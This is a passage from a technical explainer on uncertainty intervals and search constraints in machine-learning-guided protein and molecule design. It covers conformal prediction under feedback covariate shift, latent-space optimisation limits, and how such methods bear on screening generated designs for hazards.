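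Retraining the model for the proteins the search will propose is difficult, because they aren't known until the model has guided the search. The designer can instead retrain the model after each step, giving more weight to the training examples most like the current proposals. The model then effectively learns from less data, and this amount shrinks further as the proposals move away from the training set.

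Fannjiang and Listgarten also recommend building biological and physical knowledge into the model. This knowledge does not come from the training examples, so it can remain accurate farther from them. They note that the problem would disappear if the model captured the true causes of the property, but that designers almost never have such a model.

### Intervals for designed proteins

*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) calls this kind of dependence *feedback covariate shift*. The trained model determines the distribution from which the search draws a new protein. The relationship between a protein's sequence and its properties stays the same, but the new protein isn't exchangeable with the training proteins, because it comes from a different distribution that depends on the training data.

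Their method gives a range of plausible values for the property of a designed protein, as follows.

1. Take a possible value y and treat it as the designed protein's measured value.
2. For each protein, including the designed one, train a model on all the others and record the size of its prediction error.
3. Weight each error by how likely the search was to propose that protein, divided by how likely it was to appear in the training data. For a training protein, the weight uses the search that would have resulted if the model had been trained without that protein but with the designed one.
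4. Keep y if the designed protein's error is no larger than the weighted 90% quantile of the errors.
5. Repeat this for other values of y. The values kept form the interval.

The interval contains the measured value at least 90% of the time, however bad the model is. The proof requires that every protein the search proposes could have appeared in the training data.

The intervals become wider as the search moves away from the training data. The reason is easier to see in a simpler version of the method, which sets aside data for calibration. Suppose 99 calibration proteins each have a weight of 1 and the designed protein has a weight of w. The calibration proteins then make up 99/(99 + w) of the total weight. If w is above 11, this share is below 90%, so the calibration errors cannot determine a 90% limit and the interval is infinite.

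Fannjiang and colleagues tested the full method on a collection in which biologists had measured every candidate. Two fluorescent proteins differ at 13 positions, which gives 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations, and the collection records the brightness of each one in red and in blue. The researchers trained a simple model on 96, 192 or 384 random combinations. They then drew a designed protein with a probability proportional to

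exp(λ × predicted brightness).

With λ = 0, every protein is equally likely. With λ = 6, a protein is about 400 times as likely as one whose predicted brightness is lower by 1. Each experiment was repeated 2,000 times.

In the blue tests, random proteins mostly had a brightness below 0.5, while many of those designed with λ at 4 or more reached about 1.5. The search therefore found real improvements as well as errors. At most 92.4% of intervals contained the measured value, close to the guaranteed 90%, so the intervals were not much wider than the guarantee required. But they widened as λ increased. With λ = 6 and 96 or 192 training proteins, many covered the collection's entire range of brightness, so they were correct but gave the designer no information beyond that range.

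The red tests show why a designer should not rely on predictions alone. Predicted brightness kept rising as λ increased, but the intervals widened so quickly that when λ rose above 2, the lower end of the interval was less likely to exceed the brightness of one of the original proteins.

Fannjiang and colleagues also used the version with separate calibration data to predict how well the shell of a virus used in gene therapy packages its genetic cargo. This dataset was much larger, with about 8.5 million protein sequences from the shell. Coverage stayed very close to 90% for every λ from 1 to 7. Almost no intervals were infinite up to λ = 4, but more than 17% were at λ = 7. The researchers suggest λ = 4 or 5, which gives better predicted packaging than the training sequences without too much uncertainty.

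### What the intervals would mean for a safety check

The 90% is an average over many designs, not a guarantee for any one protein. Fannjiang and Listgarten explain that a guarantee for individual proteins is impossible without strong assumptions about how the property depends on the sequence. They therefore consider the intervals most useful for choosing a search method or its settings, and caution that the intervals may not suit decisions about individual proteins. Relying on average coverage could be a serious weakness when the property is hazard, because if 10% of designed molecules are toxic, a method's intervals could miss the true value for every toxic molecule, contain it for all the others, and still have 90% coverage.

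The intervals also depend on which search method proposed the sample, which its position does not reveal. If two methods propose the same protein, the interval will generally be wider for the method that usually proposes proteins farther from the training data. A Gaussian process or another Bayesian model would give the protein the same interval in both cases, because its uncertainty depends only on the model and the training data. Bayesian intervals have no guarantee of how often they contain the true value, although protein engineers have used them successfully.

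Computing the weights can also be difficult. In the protein experiments, Fannjiang and colleagues knew how the training sequences had been generated and how the search chose its proposals, but many datasets combine samples from different sources, so nobody knows the probability of each one. Estimates of the ratio also become less reliable as the two distributions move apart, which is when the correction matters most. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reports that such quantities are hard to evaluate in high-dimensional spaces, and that this has held back practical use. If the search takes little compute, a designer can at least generate as many proposals as the estimate needs.

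Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, prove that conformal guarantees can in theory cover data with any kind of dependence. The general method is far too slow to compute, but they derive practical versions for systems that repeatedly choose their own data, such as a search that measures its proposals and retrains on the results.

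### Keeping the search near the data

Another approach is to limit how far the search can go. In *latent-space optimisation*, the search chooses the generator's *latent vector* z, which the generator would ordinarily draw at random. A property model learns from designs already scored and proposes the most promising latent vector. The generator decodes it, a program or laboratory scores the result, and the cycle repeats. An ordinary search may test any option that the property model rates as promising, while SafeOpt runs a similar cycle but tests only options it can certify as safe.

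Without limits, the search often produces nonsense. In an example from *Mitigating over-exploration in latent space optimization using LES* (2024), a search for arithmetic expressions frequently returned strings such as "ssin(xxx)". The paper adds a penalty based on a score that is higher in the parts of the latent space that decode to valid results. *Return of the Latent Space COWBOYS* (2025) identifies two causes of failure: property models fitted in the latent space can be poor, and it is hard to define a search region that excludes invalid or irrelevant molecules.

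One simple remedy is to penalise distance from a starting point. *Genotype-Conditioned Molecular Generation via Evidence-Grounded Multi-Objective Latent Perturbation in Diffusion Models* (2026) starts from a molecule that the generator produced in the ordinary way, with latent vector z₀, and looks for the change δ that maximises

R(z₀ + δ) − λ‖δ‖²,

where R is the predicted reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the reward rises by g per unit in some direction, the best step has length g/(2λ). With λ = 0.5, the step is 1 when g is 1 and 10 when g is 10. The penalty therefore gives way when the model predicts a large enough improvement, even if that prediction is an error.

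*Match the Geometry Before the Surrogate* (2026) describes two other methods. LOL-BO restricts its search to local regions of the latent space. COWBOYS fits the property model separately from the generator and then combines the two by Bayesian updating.

Fan, Doumont and colleagues (2026), in *Search at the Cost of Sampling*, keep the search on a Gaussian's typical set, a thin shell with a radius of about 22.6 in 512 dimensions. Many earlier methods search a cube instead. If each coordinate can range from −3 to 3, a random point in the cube is about 39 from the centre, and nearly all of the cube lies outside the shell. Fan and colleagues point out that vectors far from the shell often decode to invalid or poor designs but can still get very high scores from the programs that evaluate them. They also report that an unrestricted search raised LogP, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves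 in fat rather than water, by generating long carbon chains. These chains do dissolve well in fat, so a search can produce unwanted designs even when the score is accurate, if the target leaves out something the designer wants.

Their method was at least as good as earlier ones at finding high-scoring molecules and pictures, and more than 100 times as fast. But computer programs assigned the scores, so the tests could not show whether the search had exploited errors in those programs.

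Keeping latent vectors on the shell also doesn't prevent them from being very unusual, for the same reason that a typicality test can pass a very unusual point. Fan and colleagues use a linear property model, which predicts z · β plus a constant for a latent vector z. On the shell, the prediction is highest when z points in the direction of β. With 512 coordinates, that prediction is 22.6 standard deviations above the average for random draws, so random sampling would practically never produce such a vector.

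The shell also does not exclude harmful designs, since nearly everything the generator ordinarily produces comes from it. Limits on the search mainly prevent nonsensical designs and reduce the property model's errors. They prevent harm only to the extent that harmful designs lie outside the permitted region.

A developer can restore the limit on false alarms by recalibrating after steering. This means holding the steering method constant, generating new outputs and having people label them. The harmless ones are then exchangeable with later harmless outputs until someone changes the steering again. The labels also help to estimate how much harm remains, but this takes very many labels. If reviewers read 10,000 randomly chosen outputs that passed the check and find nothing harmful, the true share of harmful outputs could still be as high as about 0.03% (the usual 95% limit, 3 ÷ 10,000). That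 is three times the rate in the base-rate example before any check.
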